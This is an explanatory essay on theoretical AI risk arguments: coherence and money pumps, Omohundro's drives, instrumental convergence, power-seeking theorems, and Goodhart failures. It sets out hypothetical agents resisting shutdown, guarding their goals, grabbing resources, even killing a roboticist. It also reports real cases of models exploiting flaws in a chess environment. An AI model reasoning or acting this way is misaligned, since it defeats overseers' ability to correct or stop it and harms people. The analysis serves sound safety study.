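According to *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a commentary on Gustafsson's book, some partial solutions to the shutdown problem rely on agents with incomplete preferences. The shutdown problem is the difficulty of building a capable agent that won't interfere when people want to switch it off. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down today and shutting down next week. An extra dollar for staying on would make it prefer next week, and it might pay to block the off switch. If it has a preferential gap between the two options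 instead, the extra dollar need not make it prefer next week. If Thornley is right, money pumps would give this agent no reason to complete its preferences.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he finds a gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent regards some catastrophe as so bad that it will pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, even one in a trillion. This violates continuity, and many people would find it strange. Yet the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, because its penny buys a lower risk, which it values.

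### Whether an advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even if every departure from expected utility made an agent exploitable, a capable system might not remove them all. Bales points out that some successful institutions are exploitable. On a company board with three members, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but majority voting gives the board a circular preference. Many companies decide by majority vote despite strong competition, which suggests that the danger of exploitation is small or that the advantages of voting outweigh it.

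Closing every loophole in its preferences helps an agent less than it first appears. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the things it wants to trade. An adversary who can do all this can often use lies or threats instead, and these work just as well against an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at, say, finance, which might protect it from larger losses. Calculating the expected utility of every action is computationally intractable when the system represents the world in fine detail. An approximation that needs less computation may be possible, but a system that uses it will sometimes depart from expected utility theory.

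Bales also describes a drawback of removing cyclic preferences by building a successor. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor will give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a change for the worse because it prefers C to A. Omohundro's argument depends on a system regarding the removal of a cycle as an improvement, but removing one always means giving up a preference the system now has.

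Exploitation could still have some influence despite these objections. Bales thinks development is likely to push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. For example, a system that trades with people every day will probably lose the weaknesses people know how to exploit, but it may keep others that could be exploited only through strange sequences of offers that nobody makes.

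### What the conclusion predicts

Suppose that an advanced AI does act as an expected-utility maximiser. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this tells us nothing about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

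The agent gets the highest possible score whatever it does, whether it is a robot that twitches on the floor or one that plays excellent chess.

This is also true of the agent in the money pump, as Bales shows by including the time in the description of each outcome. The agent prefers C to A at the first trade, B to C at the second and A to B at the third. "A at the first trade" and "A at the third trade" are now different outcomes, so these preferences no longer form a cycle. Perhaps the agent wanted this sequence of swaps and thought it was worth three dollars. Katja Grace (2021) notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that people often pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has tricked them.

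The agent with the egg and the album can also maximise a utility function over histories, which takes account of earlier offers. When it has the album, it refuses the egg alone if it has already turned down the egg with the dollar, but otherwise it may accept. No utility function over the items themselves captures its preferences. Thornley's objection therefore concerns preferences over outcomes in the ordinary sense.

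This is a problem for the original argument. If a utility function can depend on the whole history, no behaviour counts as a mistake, so the money pump gives the agent no reason to change. If it can depend only on things such as how much money the agent has, circular trading is clearly a mistake, but the argument then depends on the agent caring about such things, which does not follow from expected utility theory.

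*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace gives a fuller account of what that connection might be. Shah shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but Grace argues that pressure towards coherence could still make some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that an agent's actual preferences matter, not just whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its actions.

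For example, a shopping assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually aims to get its user a good membership and save money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, it has a reason to correct itself. If it can't, its developers have a reason to correct it, and a competitor that makes fewer such mistakes may replace it.

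Grace expects the corrected system to resemble the old one, with fewer conflicts between its preferences. Suppose a system sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen. After correction, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a preference for some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue its existing goals more effectively. Grace therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, although the strength of that pressure is unknown. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

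Grace's reply applies most clearly to systems that already have something like preferences. It isn't obvious what would distinguish a preference inside a machine from a tendency to behave in a certain way. Grace compares the problem to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree on where to go. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple agrees.

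### Preferences over outcomes

The argument still supports a conditional claim. If a system has lasting preferences about outcomes, and loses things it cares about by choosing inconsistently, then the system, its developers or its competitors have some reason to make its choices more consistent. Training might help to produce such preferences. For example, a developer who rewards a system for its final results will tend to penalise strategies that waste resources by going in circles. But this is evidence about how people build AI systems, and another training method could have different effects. Bales similarly argues that predictions about advanced AI need evidence about which utility functions such systems are likely to have, perhaps from current techniques.

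The conditional claim also doesn't establish that the system will be a hard maximiser. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, and considers only the swap it is currently offered. It never pays to swap for something it values less, so the money pump fails. Its preferences are consistent, even though it has not searched through all its available plans or looked for an item better than A.

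Searching for a better plan also uses resources. If the agent spent $5 on computing to find a plan worth $3 more than its current one, it would end up $2 worse off. Omohundro's reason for removing vulnerabilities was that they waste resources, and here the same reason counts against searching further.

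## The drives a maximiser was expected to have

Omohundro argued that some behaviour of an expected-utility maximiser can be predicted without knowing its utility function, because some actions raise expected utility under almost any goal. His usual example is a chess robot whose utility function counts the games it wins against good players. Its designers programmed in nothing about survival, money or computing power, but he expected it to pursue all three. He called such tendencies "drives". The main ones are self-improvement, keeping the same goals, self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

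### From expected utility to behaviour

Suppose the robot wins 10 games a day for 1,000 days, or 10,000 games in all.

Self-improvement is worthwhile because the robot spends the time once and benefits in every later game. If a day spent rewriting its search algorithm raises its winning rate by 1%, it gives up 10 wins that day and gains about 100 later. But a mistake in the rewrite would also last. If the mistake changed the robot's goals, the robot might work against its present goals for the rest of its life. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study their own design carefully before changing it.

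The robot has a reason to keep its goals because it judges every future by its current utility function. Suppose someone offers to make it value draughts as well as chess, so that it would split its time equally and win only 5,000 games of chess. The robot refuses because its current function gives no value to the draughts games, even though the altered robot would value them. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. The function might take up so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which came from Carl Shulman, is that a system in a conflict might start to value revenge, and show its opponents that it has, to deter an attack. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added cases of bargaining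 under pressure, such as a defeated military system that would accept new goals that kept part of its old ones if the alternative was destruction.

The robot has a reason to protect itself because it wins no games while unplugged. Let p be the probability that someone will unplug it today and never plug it back in. Spending the day on a secure power supply loses the robot 10 wins but saves 10,000 × p wins on average, so it should do this whenever p is above 0.1%. Omohundro went much further, arguing that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function doesn't penalise murder. It also has reasons to back up its data and spread copies of itself over several locations. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument about being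 turned off, while some people in his audiences were furious about it.

More processors would let the robot search more deeply, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Its utility function does not distinguish between earning the money and robbing a bank, so the robot compares the two only by their effect on its expected wins. It also benefits from acquiring resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* cites Daniel Dewey's argument that even a machine that only feeds itself reward might go on acquiring energy and space so that nobody could interrupt it.

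Efficiency lets the robot win more games with the resources it already has. Suppose an extra hour of computing time adds three wins if spent on endgames and one if spent on openings. The robot gains by moving hours from openings to endgames until an extra hour adds the same number of wins in both. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to memory, hardware and choosing which theorems to prove.

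In each case the robot acts because the benefit to its existing goal exceeds the cost, and under argmax any excess is enough.

In the abstract of his 2008 paper, Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense need not involve any urge, so filling in a tax form every year would count as one. Designers could counteract the drives by adding terms to the utility function, and he recommended cooperative goals and laws to restrain autonomous systems. Some goals counteract a drive without added terms. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro's prediction is therefore about what happens by default, and his argument does not establish how hard the default would be to change.

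### Instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence, in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and used it again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that some intermediate goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list of these goals closely follows Omohundro's: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

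LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the thesis with explorers who find a huge alien structure full of pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether its builders were making cars or computers, but they can infer that someone built it for a purpose, because making either one efficiently requires moving materials and power around.

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Together they cast doubt on two common reassurances, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise what people want and do it, and that a machine with a harmless goal would do no harm. Turner (2022) replies to the first in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a machine could correctly predict people's disapproval and carry on, because their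 approval is not part of its objective. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt the second, since a machine with a harmless goal could still compete with people for resources, as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does. However, orthogonality is a claim about which combinations are possible, so it provides no estimate of how likely a capable machine is to have a bad goal.

### A model with regions and resources

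Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test the claim about resources. The model's universe is divided into separate regions. An agent's stock of resources determines what it can do in each region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total utility, which is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

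Benson-Tilsen and Soares then asked whether the agent would leave a region alone if it did not care what happened there. Suppose people live in the region, and the agent can extract resources from it without any lasting loss, as when solar panels generate as much energy as was used to make them. The best result the agent can achieve elsewhere is worth 100 to it without those resources and 103 with them. They proved that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. This also holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the difference in value between the region's best and worst states is less than 3. If that difference is 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might leave the region's resources alone.

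In their small example, the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and the agent can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to get as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If region h counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all of h or all but one bit of it. If h counts for something, the agent sets some bits in h to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one 0. In either case, people in h who preferred a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be unlikely to keep it.

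Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several critics. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would ignore people. But richer supplies elsewhere don't stop an agent from also taking the ones people use, unless taking them would use up more than it gained. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had argued that intelligent machines would become ethical because they would benefit from cooperation and trade. The agent in the model trades only as long as trading brings it more than taking by force would.

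The results depend heavily on the set-up. The agent can work out the best plan in the whole universe, and it stands outside that universe, so the model represents its survival only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model may reveal little about which plans a machine with limited computing power would find. To avoid harm, they suggest either giving the machine a goal that protects what people care about or not building a maximiser.

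### Counting reward functions

The theorem about region h applies to agents that care little or nothing about that region. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) considered all possible goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

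In a simplified version of their main example, the agent starts at a fork and can't return to it. If it goes left, it reaches rooms A and B. It can stay in A for ever or alternate between A and B, but it can't stay in B. If it goes right, it reaches rooms C and D and can stay in either. It tries to maximise its long-run average reward.

If the rewards are 6 in A, 8 in B, 5 in C and 2 in D, going left is better, because alternating between A and B averages 7, while the agent can get at most 5 on the right. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, and those of B and D, going right is better. The agent can then average 7 by alternating between C and D, or get 8 by staying in D, while it can get at most 5 on the left.

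This swap works for every reward function that favours left, and different reward functions always give different results when swapped. Reward functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. The four rewards in the example can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, of which 14 favour right and 10 favour left.

Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state on, averaged again over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the long run, a dead end has a power of 0.50, room A has 0.58, and rooms C and D each have 0.67. In this example, the action that more reward functions favour also leads to more power.

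Their proof for this kind of fork needs two main conditions. The options on one side must contain an exact copy of the options on the other, once the states are relabelled. The agent must also be unable to reach either side later by another route. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this symmetry. A second theorem, for agents that care only about long-run average reward, is easier to apply because it compares only the states or cycles in which they could end up.

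Shutdown is the most important application. If a model represents being switched off as a state the agent can never leave, shutdown is one possible ending among many. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, even though most of the reward functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

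### Decision rules that do not maximise

All these results concern optimal agents, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that optimality is not necessary, so a milder choice rule may not avoid them. They simplified Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying at once, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table gives the chance of dying under three decision rules. A satisficer picks at random among options whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. A Boltzmann agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility, so it usually picks the best option but sometimes a worse one.

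| Utilities of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is certain to survive in two and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for agents that draw several options at random and take the best, and even for agents that minimise utility. Their general theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

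The theorem requires retargetability, meaning that changing the agent's goal can change its choice. It doesn't apply to an agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its goal. In the three-outcome game, each utility function that makes death the best outcome has two counterparts that make a fruit the best, one for each fruit. If survival led to 500 possible outcomes instead of two, there would be at least 500 times as many cases for survival as against it.

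To define "most goals", Turner and Tadepalli take one utility function, list every way of reassigning its values to the outcomes, and count how many of these versions favour each side. Their claim holds for every starting function, but they count each version equally, however strange or unlikely to be built, so the result is not a probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and colleagues had already noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

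The count also depends on what the goals are about. *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, gives the player five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that four of them are fatal. Most versions of a utility function that values the moves themselves favour a fatal move, but if the function values where the player ends up much later, most versions favour the safe move, because survival leads to more outcomes. Shah raised the same difficulty about utility functions that can reward any behaviour. The theorems predict survival only for agents whose goals concern later outcomes.

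The result is less discouraging for mild optimisation than it first appears. The average chance of dying over the six versions is exactly one third under all three rules in the table, as it would be for an agent that chose at random. Each outcome gets each utility equally often across the versions, so a rule that depends only on utilities can't favour any outcome on average. Agents tend to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The strength of optimisation still matters for a particular goal. When death is worth 5 and the cherry is worth 10, the maximiser always survives, but the satisficer survives only half the time. The theorem also doesn't measure how much effort or harm an agent would accept to survive.

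Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers, which sample from the best part of a trusted distribution of actions, assumes that this distribution gives every option the same probability. Designers would normally choose a different distribution, such as one based on the actions a person might take. Suppose people allow a shutdown 90% of the time, and the quantilizer samples from the best half of their actions. Actions that resist shutdown make up at most a fifth of that half, whatever the utility function, so changing the goal can't make resistance more likely than allowing shutdown. The general theorem does not cover this quantilizer, whose choices depend on more than expected utility.

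Retargetability also depends on how capable the system is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward would have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later system, explores much better and is probably much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that improvements in training will generally make systems more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach many tasks. If they are right, replacing argmax with a milder rule would not by itself remove the tendency.

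### Objections and replies

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead a chess program to act outside the game. This is a good objection to the idea that an ordinary chess engine would resist being unplugged. But Omohundro's robot is assumed to be able to predict what happens when someone pulls the plug and to choose actions that affect this. The dispute is then about whether people will build systems that plan over such a wide range of actions.

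Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed Omohundro's prediction in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They separated the claim that an AI could develop the drives from the claim that it very likely would. They thought Omohundro had given strong evidence for the weaker claim, since each step makes the system better at achieving its original goal. The stronger claim needs further assumptions, and they used people as a possible counterexample, since many don't try to become more rational and many turn down powerful careers. Omohundro had pointed to the human self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion, but this shows only that some people have the drive. A defender could reply that people have many other desires that counteract it, and can't rewrite their own minds. That reply fits Omohundro's qualification, but it also suggests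 that a machine with many goals might not develop the drives strongly.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, questioned how much follows from rationality alone. Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open. The last tendency agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this for resources. Extra resources never make their agent worse off, because it can leave them unused, and they help whenever its best plan needs them. Their result does not settle how often the best plan needs extra resources, or how often they are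 easy to acquire.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubted that it predicts much. Without information about an agent's goals, observers can't always tell which option gives it more power. Even when they can, the agent may have no reason to choose that option. In one environment described by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a power of 0.75, and going north-east leads to one with 0.67. If the rewards are random, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that power, the agent could achieve almost any goal, so observers would need to know much less about what it was trying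 to do.

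## Why a small error in the goal was expected to be disastrous

In the 2000s and 2010s, several writers on AI risk argued that a nearly good goal might be no better than a bad one. They reasoned that a small error in the goal does most of its damage among the highest-scoring outcomes, which is where a hard maximiser ends up. If machines with very different goals would all seek power, the obvious remedy is to give a powerful machine a good goal, but this argument made maximisation itself look like part of the problem.

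### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration is a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Bostrom (2003) uses it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that a machine's motives need not resemble human ones. Later, when he discusses how development could go wrong, he describes a well-meaning team that makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

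An early encyclopedia entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with the idea. The later version, *Squiggle Maximizer*, traces it to a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. Both explain that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips arouse less emotion than curing cancer or winning a war.

Many readers took the story as a warning against giving a machine a careless instruction, a failure researchers now call outer misalignment. Yudkowsky later said he had meant a different failure, in which people try to give the machine one goal but its internal processes produce another that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. Researchers call this inner misalignment.

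On either reading, the story combines the orthogonality thesis with competition for resources. It does not show that a small error would be disastrous, because making paperclips has almost nothing in common with what the designers wanted. Bostrom also mentioned a subtler possibility, in which a machine creates a world that people now think they want but that lacks something essential to human flourishing.

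### Edge cases

Other examples start from goals that sound closer to the right one. Suppose a machine tries to increase smiles as a proxy for happiness. Among ordinary options, such as telling jokes or curing illnesses, those that produce more smiles usually produce more happiness too. But the machine could get far more smiles by reshaping people's faces or, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. A machine could also eliminate cancer by killing everyone. *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry on this problem, explains that the best-scoring example of something may be very unnatural, or not an example at all.

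Real systems have found edge cases too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It earned rewards at checkpoints, so it circled to collect them and never finished the race. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment after inferring that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. None of these systems compared every possible plan, so a search much weaker than argmax can find an easily reached loophole.

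### Variables left out of the objective

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a general reason to expect such results. He argued that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

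For example, a town has 100 units of water to divide between crops and households. It needs water for both, so the value of a division is the units for crops multiplied by the units for households. The town puts a machine in charge of the water, but gives it an objective that counts only the water for crops.

| Water for crops | Water for households | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
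| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Moving water to the crops raises both the machine's score and the value to the town until the split is equal. After that, the score keeps rising while the value falls. Moving the last unit raises the score by about 1% and destroys all the remaining value, but a maximiser still moves it. If the machine had stopped at 60 units, the town would have had 96% of the best possible value despite the faulty objective.

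The households lose their water only because the crops compete for it. If each had a separate supply and the machine could not connect them, taking the households' water would not help the crops. How often Russell's claim holds therefore depends on how many things compete for the same resources.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is less obvious when the objective requires only a plausible value. A machine that must supply exactly 60 units of water to the crops gains nothing by supplying 61. But if it tries to make that supply as reliable as possible, it may still take the households' water as a reserve against drought.

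*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. Suppose the machine thinks that raising the crops' share from 90 to 100 has a 20% chance of bursting the pipes and leaving the crops with nothing. The expected supply would be 80, so the machine stays at 90. Uncertainty protects the households here only because taking their water happens to put the crops at risk too. If the machine were uncertain only about how many people would die of thirst, it would take all the water.

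### A theorem about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this argument into a mathematical model. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

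They first proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its minimum. If any omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the result is as bad as one likes. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it, provided that:

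- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every number u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem applies no matter which attributes the person leaves out or how the robot optimises. Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition because each further gain in a proxy attribute is worth less to the person.

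The second condition makes a large difference, because losses can grow without limit only if some attribute can keep falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, the system will end with those two at about 7.07 each and the others at zero. Utility may rise to 20 along the way, when all four equal 5, but it ends at 14.1, a loss of 12%, which is not disastrous.

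The theorem also assumes that the proxy omits an attribute entirely. Suppose the town's machine maximises x^1.1 × y^0.9, where x is the water for crops and y is the water for households. This objective includes both attributes but gives crops slightly too much weight. The machine chooses 55 units for crops and 45 for households, which gives the town 99% of the best possible value, and a stronger search would not lower that percentage.

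Other small errors do far more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to its final one. Suppose reaching the final goal is worth 100, but the agent must then spend about 99 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it earns about 1 per step on average. If the designers mistakenly give it a reward of 5 for each step at the intermediate goal, which has no value in itself, the agent earns more by staying there forever and never reaches the final goal. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, but the agent can collect it at every step.

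### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Leaving something out is only one way for a proxy to fail. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind such failures in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them simple formal models. All four can affect a scout who chooses basketball players by height:

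- Regressional: choosing a high proxy score also means choosing a large error. Height is only partly correlated with ability, so the tallest applicant is probably not the best player.
- Extremal: the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: an action raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Shoes with thick soles make players taller but no better at basketball.
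- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes. Applicants who know how the scout chooses may lie about their height.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure in AI involving reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to favour length. A system optimised against that model would then write longer answers that are no better.

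The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Let M be an option's proxy score, G its true value and ξ the error, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and the same variance. Someone who knows only M has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. The expected true value is therefore half the score:

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = M / 2

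An option with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. The table shows the average result when an agent picks the highest-scoring option from sets of different sizes, if G and ξ both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Proxy score of the chosen option | Its true value | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
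| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the search widens, the score exaggerates the chosen option's true value by more, but that true value also keeps rising. The chosen option is always worth about 71% of the best one available, even though the error varies as much as the value itself. Someone who knows the variances can correct the exaggeration by halving every score, which Demski and Garrabrant summarise in *Embedded Agency* (2019) as "just use Bayes". Halving the scores leaves their order unchanged, so argmax is still the best rule, and the regressional case gives no reason to optimise less. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this case does not seem to be what the original law was about.

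Extremal failure does give such a reason. Garrabrant imagines each option as a point on a graph, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical axis. Most points lie in a cloud that slopes upwards to the right, but the limits of what is possible confine them all to a large circle centred on the origin. If an agent looks at ten points and picks the one furthest to the right, it will probably get a fairly high true value, but if it looks at enough points, it will find one near the right-hand edge of the circle, where the true value is close to zero.

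### A nearly perfect goal or a weaker search

Yudkowsky concluded from examples like these that value is fragile. He argued that human values have several dimensions, some of which matter so much that losing any one of them could make the future worthless. For example, a machine whose goal included every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of a single excellent experience. He also claimed that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

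The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has reconstructed the reasoning behind this view. Two utility functions may agree well over a limited range of options but be uncorrelated over the much larger range that an extreme search covers. If so, people should expect the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function to be only as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to them.

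If this is right, designers have to specify the goal almost perfectly. Yudkowsky held that a machine could safely act without human correction only if it wanted exactly what people would want after ideal reflection.

Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the correlation breaks down. He notes Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference. Losing boredom or consciousness is like leaving households out of the water objective, but many other errors may be more like giving crops slightly too much weight.

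Carlsmith also applies the argument to people, whose values differ too. Some of his friends, for example, would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If every small difference were disastrous under extreme optimisation, most people would be paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. Either small differences matter less than the argument implies, or people's values are more alike than they seem.

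The same reasoning suggested that weakening the search could also prevent disaster, which requires both an error in the goal and a search strong enough to reach the options where the error matters. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while "optimizing too hard" leads away from what is typical. Either a better objective or a machine that stopped at 60 units could help the town. People who doubted that anyone could write down human values exactly found a weaker search more promising.

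Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argued that designing machines to optimise a fixed, known objective would become untenable because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. He proposed instead that machines should be uncertain about the true objective.

### When the inference holds

A small error in the goal is disastrous only if the system can cause a disaster. A thermostat with a target one degree too high makes a room one degree too warm, because it can only switch the heating on and off. The smiling faces and paperclip factories are possible only if a machine can rearrange much of the world.

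The search must also be strong enough to find those options. Maier and colleagues argue that trained models never fully satisfy their objectives. A finite network can't represent every function, its training data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best settings. For instance, if most insect photographs in the training data show the insects on leaves, a model may learn to associate leaves with insects and fail on other backgrounds. Such a system does not exactly maximise the objective its designers wrote.

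Maier and colleagues see this as an additional danger, because it means even a perfect objective would not produce the intended behaviour. If they are right, specifying the goal more carefully can't fully solve the problem.

Finally, the error must grow faster than the true value among the highest-scoring options. The table above shows that more search keeps helping when errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found that more search can become harmful if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values.

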